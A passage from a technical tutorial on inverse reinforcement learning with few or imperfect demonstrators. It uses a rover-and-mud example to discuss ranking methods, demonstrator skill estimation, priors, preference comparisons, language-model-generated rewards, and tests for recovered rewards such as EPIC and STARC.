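Suppose a beginner makes three drives of 12, 10 and 8 steps and ranks the shorter ones higher. The ranking implies that each step lowers the total reward. A planner using that reward will take the 6-step route, which is better than any of the beginner's drives. Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL would treat the wandering as typical and infer that each step lowers the reward only a little. Neither method would learn anything about mud, because none of the drives crossed it.

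T-REX needs someone who knows which drives were better. D-REX, a successor from 2020, creates the ranking automatically. It trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, adds increasing amounts of random movement, and assumes that the noisier attempts are worse. This is reasonable when the demonstrator is better than random in every respect that matters, but it fails for the driver who never noticed the short route. Adding noise to a policy that imitates their dry drives makes the rover enter the mud more often. D-REX would rank those attempts lower and could infer a dislike of mud that the driver does not have.

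*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* raises two other objections to ranking. The theory behind ranking shows when a robot can do better than its demonstrators, but not when it will recover the true reward. Ranking is also impossible when demonstrators are equally good overall but at different things, such as one driver who handles mud well and another who handles gravel well.

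### Estimating each person's skill

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, replace the ranking with a separate estimate of each person's errors. Demonstrator *i* has a reliability β_*i* and a bias ε_*i*, which shifts the weights they act on away from the true weights θ:

$$\pi_i(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\beta_i\,Q_{\theta+\varepsilon_i}(s,a)\big)$$

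The bias accounts for people who consistently pursue a slightly wrong goal, and the reliability accounts for people who pursue the right goal erratically. An earlier version of the method, based on behaviour cloning, allowed only for erratic experts.

The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Predict each person's behaviour from the current θ, ε_*i* and β_*i*.
2. Compare the predicted feature totals with those in the person's recordings.
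3. Adjust each ε_*i* to bring that person's totals closer together, and adjust θ using everyone's differences, with more weight on people who have a high β_*i*.
4. Lower β_*i* if the predicted behaviour earns more than the person did, by the reward they seem to be pursuing, and raise it if the prediction earns less.

Suppose two rover drivers both have *m* = 3.5, but one is reliable (β = 2) and the other erratic (β = 0.5). The reliable driver takes the detour on 95% of drives where it adds 2 steps and 27% where it adds 4. The erratic driver takes it on 68% and 44%. Fitting each driver separately gives *m* = 3.5 and the correct β for both. Fitting all the drives as if they came from one person gives *m* = 3.42, which is close enough for most purposes. Differences in reliability alone may therefore do little harm if the analyst estimates β from the data instead of fixing it in advance.

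Differences in bias are harder to deal with. If one driver behaves as though *m* = 3 and the other as though *m* = 5, the true value could be 3, with a bias of +2 in the second driver, or 5, with a bias of −2 in the first. It could even be 30, with large biases in both. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true reward is among the best-fitting ones, but note that others fit equally well. The analyst needs a further assumption, such as that biases are small and cancel out, which would put *m* at 4. That assumption fails if the drivers share a bias, for example because none of them was told about the short route.

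A method that measures skill by consistency can also misjudge demonstrators. Someone who never notices the short route takes the dry one every time, which can look like very high reliability. Two people may also want different things, and the model would then count that difference as an error by one of them.

Beliaev and Pedarsani report good results on simulated and human data, including tests where the method learned only from existing recordings. Those tests measure how well the learned policy performs, which matters for a robot, but they don't show that the method correctly separated each person's goals, bias and noise.

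### Combining several imperfect demonstrators

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* avoids a detailed model of how people err. For each demonstrator *k*, the analyst states the largest loss of return, ε_*k*, that this person's mistakes could cause. (The symbol ε here is a single number, not a set of biased weights.) The method keeps every reward function that is consistent with all of these limits:

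$$\mathcal R=\bigcap_{k}\big\{r:\;J^*(r)-J^{k}(r)\le\varepsilon_k\big\}$$

*J*\*(*r*) is the best possible return under *r*, and *J^k*(*r*) is what demonstrator *k* earned. Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of possible reward functions but never enlarge it. Even a poor demonstrator can rule out reward functions that the others leave possible, especially by visiting states the others never reached. From the remaining set, the method selects the reward function under which the demonstrators most outperform a policy known to be bad, such as moving at random.

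The researchers tested this on grids of 20 by 20 cells with 20 portals that could shorten the journey. Each demonstrator was a program that could use only some of the portals. The score was the loss of return for the truly optimal policy under the inferred reward, so lower is better.

| Demonstrators | New method | Maximum-entropy IRL |
|---|---|---|
| One, who knows one portal | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| Twenty, who know from 1 to all 20 portals | 0.002 | 0.330 |
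| One, who knows one portal (separate test) | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| Twenty, who each know a different portal | 0.043 | 0.550 |

The last row is the most interesting because nobody in that group performed well overall. Maximum-entropy IRL hardly improved because it fitted the average behaviour, in which most people walk past most portals. The new method instead combined what each person knew.

A similar test used a small language model and arithmetic problems that required up to five tools. Each simulated demonstrator used one tool correctly and made dummy calls to the others. The researchers measured how often the learned model scored a perfect answer above a nearly perfect one. The new method did so 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32.3%, worse than guessing, because it rewarded the mistakes that most demonstrators made.

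The method's result depends on the declared limits. Suppose *m* is really 3, and on the original map one driver always goes round while another always goes through. The second driver loses 1 per drive. If the analyst declares that neither loses more than 0.5, the first driver's record implies that *m* is at least 1.5 and the second's implies that it is at most 2.5. The range of 1.5 to 2.5 excludes the true value, and nothing in the output reveals the mistake. If the analyst raises both limits to 1, the range becomes 1 to 3, which includes the true value. But both ranges include values above and below 2, so neither shows whether a robot should go round.

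In the grid tests, the researchers set the limit at 0.1 for every demonstrator. When the limits are unknown, they recommend starting with generous ones and tightening them while checking how well the result performs on validation data. For human preferences, this requires someone who knows what good performance looks like. A maximum loss is at least easier to explain and dispute than a value of β, and an analyst can ask the drivers how large they think their mistakes were.

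### Demonstrators who are still learning

All of these methods assume that a person's way of acting doesn't change, but someone new to a task is usually still learning what works, and sometimes what they like. Suppose a driver avoids the mud for 20 drives, tries it, finds that it hardly matters, and then avoids it on only 5 of the next 20. With β = 1, fitting all 40 drives gives *m* = 2.51, so a robot would avoid the mud, whereas fitting only the last 20 gives *m* = 0.90, so it would drive through.

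*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps someone choose among options whose value the person discovers only by trying them. The main finding, which Chan still considers important in a later review, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, is that a robot that ignores the person's learning may stop them from ever finding out what they prefer. For example, a robot that took over after the rover driver's first 20 drives would always go round the mud, so the driver would never try it. But Chan also writes that the setting may have been too simple to be interesting, that it is not obvious how to build human learning into a practical algorithm, and that a test with real human data would have made the work much stronger.

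Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can infer from only watching a learner. One of the two kinds of learner they consider is a *no-regret* learner, whose average loss per step, compared with the best choice, shrinks towards zero. An observer can find this learner's best option by predicting that it is whatever the learner did last. But the observer cannot be guaranteed to learn how much better that option is. Someone who always picks the first option might value only that option, or might value all of them equally. Similarly, a rover driver who settles on the dry route and never leaves it shows only that *m* is at least 2.

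The other kind of learner makes Boltzmann choices based on estimates of the reward that improve over time. The observer can recover the size of the learner's preferences by counting how often it has taken each action and converting the shares into rewards with the Boltzmann formula, which requires knowing β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the learner's errors shrink quickly enough, the observer's average error shrinks too. Their limit on the observer's error is looser when the learner rarely takes some action.

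For the driver who discovers the mud after 20 drives, the estimate of *m* from all the drives slowly approaches the true value of 0.90. It is 2.51 after 40 drives, 1.59 after 100 and 1.09 after 400. A laboratory with only 40 drives should therefore look for the change and analyse the later drives separately. Abdel Sadek and colleagues present only theory, and nobody has shown that beginners with a gamepad learn in either of the ways it describes.

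### What to do with a few drivers

Most of these problems are easier to prevent than to correct. Before recording, each driver should try every route, including the ones they don't expect to like, and practise until their times stop improving. The analyst should keep each person's drives separate, have everyone drive on at least two maps, and fit each person's data individually before combining any of it. If two drivers' intervals are far apart, asking them why is worthwhile before averaging, because one may have misunderstood the task or they may want different things.

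Comparing the first and second halves of a session can reveal learning, but the check is weak when there are few demonstrations. If a driver goes round on all of the first ten drives, going round on six of the next ten could be chance (Fisher's exact test gives *p* = 0.09), while five of ten would be stronger evidence of a change (*p* = 0.03). An analyst who suspects learning but can't show it can report two estimates, one from all the drives and one from the second half.

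## Supplementing a small set with other information

A laboratory that can't record more drives can still learn more about its drivers. It can assume that the reward has a simple form, use information from related tasks, ask the driver questions, or use what a language model has learned from text. All of these can make the estimate of the reward more precise, but only what the driver does or says is evidence about that particular driver.

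### Assuming that few features matter

Suppose the analyst lists 20 features the driver might care about, such as mud, gravel, shade and slope. With one weight for each of *d* features, the squared error after *n* independent choices is of the order of *d*/*n*, as before. If the driver cares about only *k* of the features, the reward is *sparse*, and the analyst can do better even without knowing which features they are. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, prove that the best achievable error then falls to the order of

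$$\frac{k}{n}\ln\frac{d}{k}$$

They study choices between pairs of options, not demonstrations, but the rover's choice between two routes has the same form. If 2 of the 20 features matter, *k* ln(*d*/*k*) is 4.6 instead of 20, so the analyst needs roughly a quarter as many choices.

The formula leaves out large constants. If the weights and the differences between options are all scaled to a length of at most 1, the upper limit that Yao and colleagues prove for the error stays above the largest possible error until *n* reaches about 2,400. The formula is therefore better for comparing lists of features than for planning a session.

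With 20 features, an analyst can fit all 190 pairs and keep the best. For longer lists, the usual shortcut is to subtract a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many weights to zero.

Sparsity doesn't help when features always occur together. Suppose the short route crosses one muddy cell and two shaded ones, while the dry route crosses neither. If *h* is the dislike of a shaded cell and the driver takes the dry route three times in four, the data determine only that *m* + 2*h* = 3.10. Mud alone (*m* = 3.10) and shade alone (*h* = 1.55) fit equally well, but a penalty on the size of the weights favours shade because it needs the smaller weight. A robot using the result would drive through mud in the sun. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring that, in any small group of features, none is an exact combination of the others. To separate the effects of mud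 and shade, the analyst needs a map with mud but no shade.

### Assuming that the reward changes rarely

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) considers a reward that can change during a trajectory, as when a walker explores, gets thirsty and heads for water, then goes home. Potential shaping leaves one free number per state when the reward is fixed, but one per state and time step when it changes, or 1,250 for a grid of 25 cells and 50 steps.

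They reduce this ambiguity by looking for the reward that changes the fewest times. Their algorithm starts at the end of the task and works backwards, extending each interval for as long as a single reward can explain the behaviour. They prove that it finds the smallest number of changes in reasonable time, although several rewards may achieve that number.

They also consider rewards built from a few features that are not specified in advance. With five actions per cell, the reward is a table of 125 rows and 50 columns, one column per time step, or 6,250 numbers. If two features with weights that change over time generate the table, it has *rank* 2, and 346 numbers are enough to specify it. Finding the table of lowest rank is hard, so they minimise the sum of the table's singular values, a standard substitute for rank.

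When Shehab and colleagues gave this second method the demonstrator's exact policy, it recovered both features, and the learned reward also worked well on grids with new barriers. Learning from recordings took much more data. In a test with five true changes, the first method found an average of 1.1 from 200,000 trajectories, 3.5 from a million and all five from 8 million. It needed so many partly because it estimates the action probabilities separately for every cell and time step, and partly because the researchers set a very strict confidence level. The methods' assumptions reduce ambiguity, but they don't make a few dozen demonstrations sufficient.

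### Borrowing from related tasks

Demonstrations of related tasks are often easier to get than more demonstrations of the task at hand. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, assume that the learner has between 2 and 25 demonstrations of a new task and 200 of each of several related tasks. It can practise the new task but not the related ones. Their reward for each move is

$$\tilde R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = d(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,\big[p(s_t)-p(s_{t+1})\big]$$

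Here *d* is a discriminator trained across all the tasks. It takes a demonstration and a single move, and estimates the probability that an expert at the demonstrated task would have produced that move. Its negative examples are moves from other tasks and from the learner's own attempts.

The function *p* estimates how many steps a state is from the nearest expert state, so the learner earns a reward for returning to demonstrated states. Training makes *p* as large as possible, provided that it is zero at demonstrated states and falls by no more than a fixed amount in one step. *p* therefore ends up close to the length of the shortest path back that the learner has found.

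Because *p* enters the reward as a difference between successive states, this part is close to potential shaping. It helps the learner find a good policy but has little effect on which policy is best, so any information about the demonstrator's preferences has to come through *d*.

Liu and Zhang tested the method on nine simulated tasks: a maze, stacking blocks, and seven manipulation tasks such as opening a drawer. It succeeded 81.2% of the time on average. The best of nine other methods, a form of behaviour cloning that also used the related tasks, averaged 40.7%. GAIL averaged 35.9% and a multi-task version of AIRL 26.1%. Compared with the best other method on each task, the new method's success rate was 24.7 percentage points higher on average.

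The results varied between tasks. On block stacking, the method scored 61.6% against 25.9% for the runner-up. On locking a door, it scored 57.6% against 52.0%, with wide and overlapping confidence intervals. In the maze, it scored 94.1% from two demonstrations, but a method that ignored the related tasks scored 96.0%. With 200 demonstrations of the target task, the advantage shrank, with the method scoring 85% against an average of 70% for three standard methods.

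All the demonstrations came from planners and scripted policies. The tasks differed in their goals, such as which block to stack on which, but not in preferences about how to reach them. Suppose every related task came from drivers who cross mud freely, but the new driver avoids it. The discriminator has learned to tell tasks apart by their goals, so it may accept a move through mud as expert behaviour if it leads to the right goal. The method also adds states to its expert set when the discriminator is confident about them. Adding the mud states would set *p* to zero there and remove the guidance that leads the rover away from the mud.

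A Bayesian calculation for the rover shows how large this effect can be. Suppose earlier drivers had an average *m* of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the analyst uses a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation as the prior for a new driver. With β = 1 and a step cost of 1, nine dry drives in ten would give *m* = 4.20 on their own. With the prior, the most probable value is exactly 2, at which a driver has no preference between the two routes. After 36 dry drives in 40, the most probable value is still only 2.90, and a robot using it would cross the mud where the detour adds 4 steps, although this driver probably wouldn't. If the prior's standard deviation were 2, the first ten drives would give 3.6.

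The spread between earlier drivers therefore matters as much as their average, and an estimate of it from a handful of colleagues in one laboratory will probably be too low. It is safer to reuse information from earlier drivers about things that are likely to be the same for everyone, such as how the rover moves and how tiring it is to turn the stick, and to use a wide prior for the preference itself.

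### Asking people to compare

An analyst can also show the driver two recordings and ask which is better. If the answers follow the Boltzmann model, each one adds a factor to the likelihood, just as a drive does. The recordings can come from maps the driver has never used.

This can distinguish the two earlier drivers who behave identically on the original map, one with a step cost of 1 and *m* = 3.10, the other with a step cost of 0.1 and *m* = 1.30. If the driver watches both routes on the map where the detour adds 6 steps and picks the muddy one in four independent comparisons, those answers are about 66 times as probable for the first driver as for the second, with β = 1. Watching also removes the device bias because it takes no thumb effort. But the calculation assumes that people judge a video by the same reward they pursue when driving, and de Heuvel and colleagues found that even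 changing the display altered many people's choices.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues combined demonstrations with preference comparisons on nine games. They first trained a policy to imitate the demonstrations, then improved it using a reward model trained on comparisons between clips of about 1.7 seconds. With about 1,000 comparisons, the combination beat imitation alone in seven games. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score, and a single demonstrated episode often produced much of the gain. Without demonstrations, the agents made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye because they never reached the parts of the game that the comparisons needed to cover.

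In most of these experiments, a program answered using the true score. Human answers led to clearly worse results in three games. People tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and the resulting reward trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, people also penalised dying, which the score doesn't do. That counted as an error in the experiment, but it could be correct if the goal is to learn what people want.

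*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) makes the questions more specific. It lets people name the qualities on which they compare a robot's attempts, and trains a single reward model that takes the quality's name as an input. A driver could then judge two routes separately for cleanliness and speed, and the separate judgments would help show which feature matters.

### Starting from an agent that has watched many people

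Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, used a large collection of ordinary play to reduce the number of comparisons they needed. They trained an agent on 9,875 hours of people playing the team game Bleeding Edge, then tried to make it run to one particular launch pad out of three. The initial agent reached any of the three pads in 56% of attempts. After further training on 300 selected trajectories, 100 for each pad, that rose to 89%.

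The researchers then trained a reward model to predict which of two attempts was better, using the agent's internal representation of the screen as input. About 100 comparisons were enough for over 90% accuracy on new pairs. Random representations did worse at every dataset size. The network had already learned to recognise places and movements from the large dataset, so the reward model only had to learn from the comparisons which pad was preferred. A rule chose the better attempt in each pair, so the experiment didn't test how well the method copes with human inconsistency.

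Training the agent with this reward worked well for the left pad, but for the right pad the success rate reached only about 40% after a day. Jelley and colleagues traced this to the 300 selected trajectories, which had made the agent's behaviour less varied. Only 1% of its successful runs to the right pad began from the right-hand starting points, so it almost never earned the reward from there. Additional training on the 20% of attempts that the reward model scored highest largely fixed the problem. The same caution applies to newer agents such as Lumine and ZETA, which have also learned games from thousands of hours of play, because a comparison can favour a behaviour only if the agent sometimes produces it.

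### Using language models to choose features

A driver who says "keep out of the mud" gives information that the drives may lack. In the example with shade, the instruction shows that mud matters, and if shade doesn't, the estimate is *m* = 3.10. The instruction doesn't show how many extra steps the driver would accept to avoid mud, so that information still has to come from the drives.

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, automate this use of language. Their robot arm carries a mug near a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe the scene. A language model reads the instruction and marks each number as relevant or irrelevant. Training then adds a penalty to the usual maximum-entropy objective:

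$$\lambda\sum_{j}(1-\text{mask}_j)\,\big|r(s^{(j)})-r(s)\big|$$

Here mask_*j* is 1 if the number is relevant and 0 if not, and *s*^(*j*) is the same state with random noise added to number *j*. Training therefore makes the reward function insensitive to the numbers that the language model marked as irrelevant.

In simulation, a method that used the instruction only as an extra input needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match the new method. On a real arm, the new method's regret on unfamiliar preferences was 44.8% lower than the other method's, and 59.4% lower when the researchers supplied perfect masks. The real-robot data consisted of 1,200 demonstrations by two experts, covering 50 preferences, so the method needs few demonstrations per preference but many in total.

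Vague instructions cause more errors. If someone says only "stay away", the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path and guesses what the person was avoiding. Its guesses included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. Masks based on these guesses contained fewer irrelevant numbers than masks based on the vague instructions, but missed 12% of the relevant ones instead of 9%. Missing a relevant number is the more serious error, because the penalty then trains the reward to ignore something the person cares about. Hwang and colleagues used GPT-4o for the masks and GPT-5 for the guesses, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes. In a small study, it is easier to ask the person what to stay away from.

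A language model can also write the reward function itself. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), the model writes candidates as Python code, looks at the states they score wrongly, and revises them over many rounds. On tasks in BabyAI, a set of simple grid worlds, the method used 8 expert trajectories per task, while GAIL used 2,000. Agents trained on the resulting rewards succeeded at least as often as GAIL on every task listed in the main results, and a single reward for many tasks led to 92% success against 31%. People can also read and check the code.

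That comparison somewhat favours the method, because its code read an exact description of the grid while GAIL's reward model worked from images. The method also did worse than GAIL with 200 trajectories on a simulated humanoid, where the states contain many more numbers. More importantly for preferences, the BabyAI experiments counted only the last state of each expert trajectory as a positive example. For the rover, the resulting code would recognise the goal but not account for the mud on the way.

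*Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents FLORA, a method that learns a reward from five demonstrations. FLORA tracks points on the gripper and objects, has a language model write a formula for progress, and uses an optimiser to tune the numbers in the formula. A real robot arm trained with this reward opened a box in 20 of 20 trials after 20 minutes of practice, against 8 of 20 with a learned reward model and none with a plain success signal. When the researchers replaced the formula with a neural network trained on the same five successes, the network tracked progress slightly better but was worse at ranking failed attempts, with a correlation of 0.60 compared with 0.80 for the formula.

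FLORA adds its progress measure to a success signal as potential shaping, which by design cannot change the best policy. This keeps the robot from exploiting errors in the formula, but it also means the formula cannot make the robot prefer one successful route over another. The rover would learn more quickly to reach the goal, but the driver's dislike of mud would have no effect on the best route.

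A model can even answer the comparison questions. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) gives a vision-language model a written task description, has it compare pairs of clips, and trains a policy directly on the answers. It reports better results on simulated manipulation than earlier methods that generate rewards with such models. This is a reasonable way to teach a robot what opening a drawer looks like. But when the question is how much one driver minds mud, the model's answers can only reflect the description and what it learned about people in general. The analyst should therefore treat them as a prior, much like the average of earlier drivers, and not as answers from the driver.

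### Synthetic demonstrations

Software can turn one recording into hundreds by moving the objects, changing the starting position or adding small disturbances to the path. This gives a cloned policy more situations to learn from, and it can stop a discriminator from memorising a few recordings. But it adds no evidence about preferences. If *D* is the set of real recordings and *D*′ is a set of copies made from *D* by a procedure that doesn't depend on *m*, then

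$$P(m \mid D, D') = P(m \mid D)$$

because anyone who has the real recordings could have made the copies without knowing anything more about the driver.

Standard software treats the copies as new drives, which is the same mistake as counting every row of a log as a separate choice. If an analyst makes 100 versions each of three dry drives and one muddy drive, the 95% interval for *m* shrinks to between 2.9 and 3.3, as if the analyst had recorded 400 separate drives, 300 of them dry. Giving each version a weight of 1/100 in the likelihood prevents this.

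Copies can also introduce false evidence. Suppose the software stretches the map so that the detour adds 4 steps instead of 2, and adjusts each recorded path to fit. In the copies, the driver still takes the detour three times in four even though it is longer, so fitting them gives *m* = 4 + ln 3, or 5.10, instead of 3.10. Mirroring the grid from north to south is safer because it leaves the lengths unchanged, but it assumes that the driver doesn't favour one side.

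Ibarz and colleagues tried something similar with comparisons. After the agent had learned to imitate the demonstrations, they paired clips of its first attempts with random clips from the demonstrations, and automatically labelled the demonstration as better. This assumed that the demonstrator always plays better than the agent, and added no new human judgement. The labels helped in three games that require a lot of exploration. They hurt performance in Breakout, because the demonstrators had not used the best strategy, which is to tunnel through the wall and bounce the ball behind it.

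Synthetic trajectories are more useful as alternatives that the driver could have chosen. Maximum-entropy IRL compares each demonstration with the other possible trajectories, and when there are too many to list, a simulator can generate a sample. The analyst should label these trajectories as alternatives and keep only the ones the driver knew about and could have produced with the gamepad.

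## Testing a recovered reward function

If a robot drives just as the demonstrator did, that is weak evidence that its recovered reward function is correct, because a cloned policy would drive the same way without any reward function. Fu and colleagues gave AIRL and GAIL 50 demonstrations of each of four simulated tasks. GAIL scored 1,359 and AIRL 1,239 on a four-legged walker, while GAIL scored 1,643 and AIRL 1,840 on a running robot. Only AIRL recovers a reward function, but readers couldn't tell that from the scores. Fu and colleagues compare such experiments, in which nothing changes after training, to "testing on the training set".

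A wrong reward function can also pass a test. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, describe a person who prefers state A to B and B to C. A robot that has learned the order A, C, B will go to A, as it should. If someone blocks the way to A, it will go to C, the state the person likes least.

Better tests look for situations in which a wrong reward would lead to different behaviour. The next four run roughly from weakest to strongest.

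### Predicting held-out choices

The easiest test is to fit the reward to some of the recordings and predict the rest. The result depends heavily on how the analyst splits the recordings. Suppose a driver takes the dry route on seven drives and the muddy route on three, which makes 54 rows. A cloned policy that repeats the most common action in each cell agrees with 51 of the rows, or 94%, because the driver always took the same action in every cell except the start. But it predicts the route correctly on only seven of the ten drives, no better than guessing "dry" every time. An analyst who holds out random rows will see a score near 94% and learn almost nothing about the driver's preferences, so it is better to hold out whole drives.

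A held-out map is a harder test than held-out drives on the original map, which can't distinguish the two drivers who behave identically there (*m* = 3.10 with a step cost of 1, and *m* = 1.30 with a step cost of 0.1). On the map where the detour adds 6 steps, five drives through the mud are about 190 times as probable for the first driver as for the second. A new map can also expose a reward that relies on the wrong feature, such as shade that always came with mud on the original map. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) shows that learned rewards can rely on the wrong features and lead to poor behaviour.

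If the robot will serve people who gave no demonstrations, the analyst should also hold out each driver's demonstrations in turn. Failure on this test may mean only that the drivers want different things. If the robot will serve one driver, a later session by that driver is the better test.

Predicted probabilities are more informative than counts of correct guesses. On the original map, *m* = 3 and *m* = 30 both make the dry route the best guess, so they produce the same number of correct guesses, even though a single held-out muddy drive nearly rules out *m* = 30.

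### Training a new policy on the reward

The next test is to freeze the reward, train a new policy on it from scratch, and watch what the policy does. The rover's feature-matching weights reproduced the driver's mix of routes but rewarded every step, so the new policy never stops driving and the flaw is immediately obvious.

Testing a recovered reward by training a new policy on it matters most for adversarial methods such as AIRL. Gleave and colleagues ran two versions of AIRL on a maze where a policy trained on the true reward scores −5.2. The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, but new policies trained on those rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. The rewards seem to have been reasonable for the moves the original policies made, but not for the clumsy moves of a policy just starting to learn.

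Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *EvIL*, found the same problem in several simulated movement tasks, even when the environment stayed the same. They explain that older methods, such as maximum-entropy IRL, find the best behaviour again for each candidate reward, which already tests the final reward this way. Newer methods save computation by improving the policy only a little each time. The rewards worked better for new policies when the researchers averaged several reward models, occasionally reset the policy during training, and used a more stable training objective.

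A learned reward can work well for the policy trained alongside it and still train new policies badly. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) learned rewards for a simulated running robot from comparisons that a program made using the true reward. When they trained the original policy for longer between rounds of comparisons, it ran better, but new policies trained on the resulting reward ran worse. They suspect that the comparisons came to cover mostly good running and contained little information about how to get from bad running to good. They did not see this trend in their small grid tasks. Demonstrations from a skilled operator could easily leave the same gap.

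A new policy can also fail because the training algorithm did not work. To check, the analyst can compare the new policy's total learned reward with that of the demonstrations. If the new policy's total is lower, the training failed and the test does not show whether the reward is right. If its total is higher but its behaviour is clearly worse, the reward is wrong.

### Changing the map or the dynamics

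Fu and colleagues tested AIRL's reward on a four-legged walker with two legs disabled, and it carried over only partly. A policy trained on it scored 130.3, compared with −58.8 for the policy copied from GAIL and 315.5 for one trained on the true reward. They also moved a wall in a maze to block the old path to the goal. Policies trained on one version of AIRL's reward still reached the goal consistently.

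Other researchers have had trouble repeating these results. *f-IRL* (2020) reports that AIRL didn't match its published score on the disabled walker. When Gleave and colleagues moved the wall in their version of the maze, policies trained on AIRL's rewards scored −22.7 and −29.0, compared with −6.6 for the true reward. These failures are a reason for anyone using AIRL to test transfer on their own task.

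The changes used to test a recovered reward should resemble those the robot will meet. According to *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), one demonstrator's behaviour can be enough to guarantee that a reward carries over to small changes in the dynamics. Making the robot slip is an easy change to simulate. Gleave and colleagues give two rewards for a small grid that lead to the same route when every move succeeds. When moves can slip, one of the rewards makes a longer route best because it places a large penalty on a cell next to the shorter route.

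These experiments use a true reward to score the new policy. When the demonstrations come from a person, the analyst has to compare the policy with that person's own drives on the new map, or ask the person.

### Asking the demonstrator

The earlier driver with *m* = 1 never noticed that the rover could cross mud, so a reward with a large *m* predicts all their held-out drives. A new policy trained on that reward sensibly goes round the mud, and the driver will go round it on a new map too. The error comes to light only when someone shows the driver the short route and they say they would have preferred it, because the other tests all assume that what people did reflects what they wanted.

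A simple test uses ten pairs of recordings, each showing the robot's planned route and a reasonable alternative. The pairs should come from situations where the plausible reward functions rank the routes differently. The driver should not know which route is the robot's, and repeating a few pairs shows how consistent the answers are. A driver with no preference would have about a 5% chance of picking the robot's route in at least eight of the ten pairs, and about a 1% chance of picking it in at least nine. Asking the driver for reasons also helps, since an answer like "that slope is slippery" may reveal a feature missing from the list. The driver can judge only the situations in the recordings, so approval doesn't establish that the reward function works in others.

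### Measuring the distance between two rewards

In a simulation, the analyst knows the true reward and can compare the recovered one with it. Subtracting one from the other doesn't show how well they match, because multiplying a reward by a positive constant can make the difference large without changing the behaviour it leads to. The difference can also be small when the behaviour is opposite, as it is between a reward with very small values and its negative.

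Gleave and colleagues' measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), removes such harmless differences in two steps. It first puts each reward into a standard form that cancels any potential shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here *A* is a random action, and *S* and *S*′ are random states. Raising the potential of *s* lowers the reward of every move out of *s* equally, so subtracting the average over those moves cancels the change. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of moves, which ignores scale. The distance is

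$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

For the rover, suppose waiting at the goal has zero reward, there is no discount, and the sample covers all ten destination cells equally. The distance between *m* = 1.9 and *m* = 2.1 is only 0.02. These values favour different routes on the original map, but taking the wrong one loses very little reward. The distance between *m* = 3 and *m* = 30 is 0.14 because they favour different routes on maps with longer detours, even though both favour the dry route on the original map.

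Gleave and colleagues prove that the loss from optimising the wrong reward shrinks to zero as the distance does, even under new dynamics, provided the sample covers the moves the optimal policies make. The bound is very loose. For ten cells, four actions, a discount of 0.95 and an evenly spread sample, it can be 128,000 times the product of the distance and the typical size of the reward. The distance was still a useful guide in the maze. The two AIRL rewards were 0.57 and 0.78 from the truth, while a reward learned from preferences was 0.07 away and produced policies about as good as those from the true reward.

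EPIC's weakness is that the distance it measures depends on which moves are sampled. To show this, Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near a spot behind the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.02 with moves from random driving and below 0.001 with moves from an expert, but a policy trained on it scored −30.4. Mixing random and expert driving raised the distance to 0.40, because the mixture reached the spot more often. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticizes EPIC for evaluating learned rewards on moves unlike their training data, where their values may be inaccurate.

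Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, also point out that EPIC can report a positive distance between rewards that rank every policy in the same order. Their own family of measures takes the dynamics into account. One member replaces each reward with

$$c(R)(s,a) = E\big[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big]$$

where *S*′ is now a next state drawn from the actual dynamics and *V*^π is the value of each state under some fixed policy, such as moving at random. This cancels shaping. It also averages over the possible outcomes of each action, so rewards for impossible moves have no effect. STARC then divides each result by its overall size and measures the distance between them.

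The STARC distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order in a given environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that it gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, one STARC measure correlated at 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for EPIC.

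The distance measure works less well when the analyst has to estimate it from samples. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between two equivalent rewards, on a scale where opposite rewards are 2 apart. Noise can only increase the estimate, so in large environments the measure is good for ranking rewards but not for certifying that a particular reward is correct.

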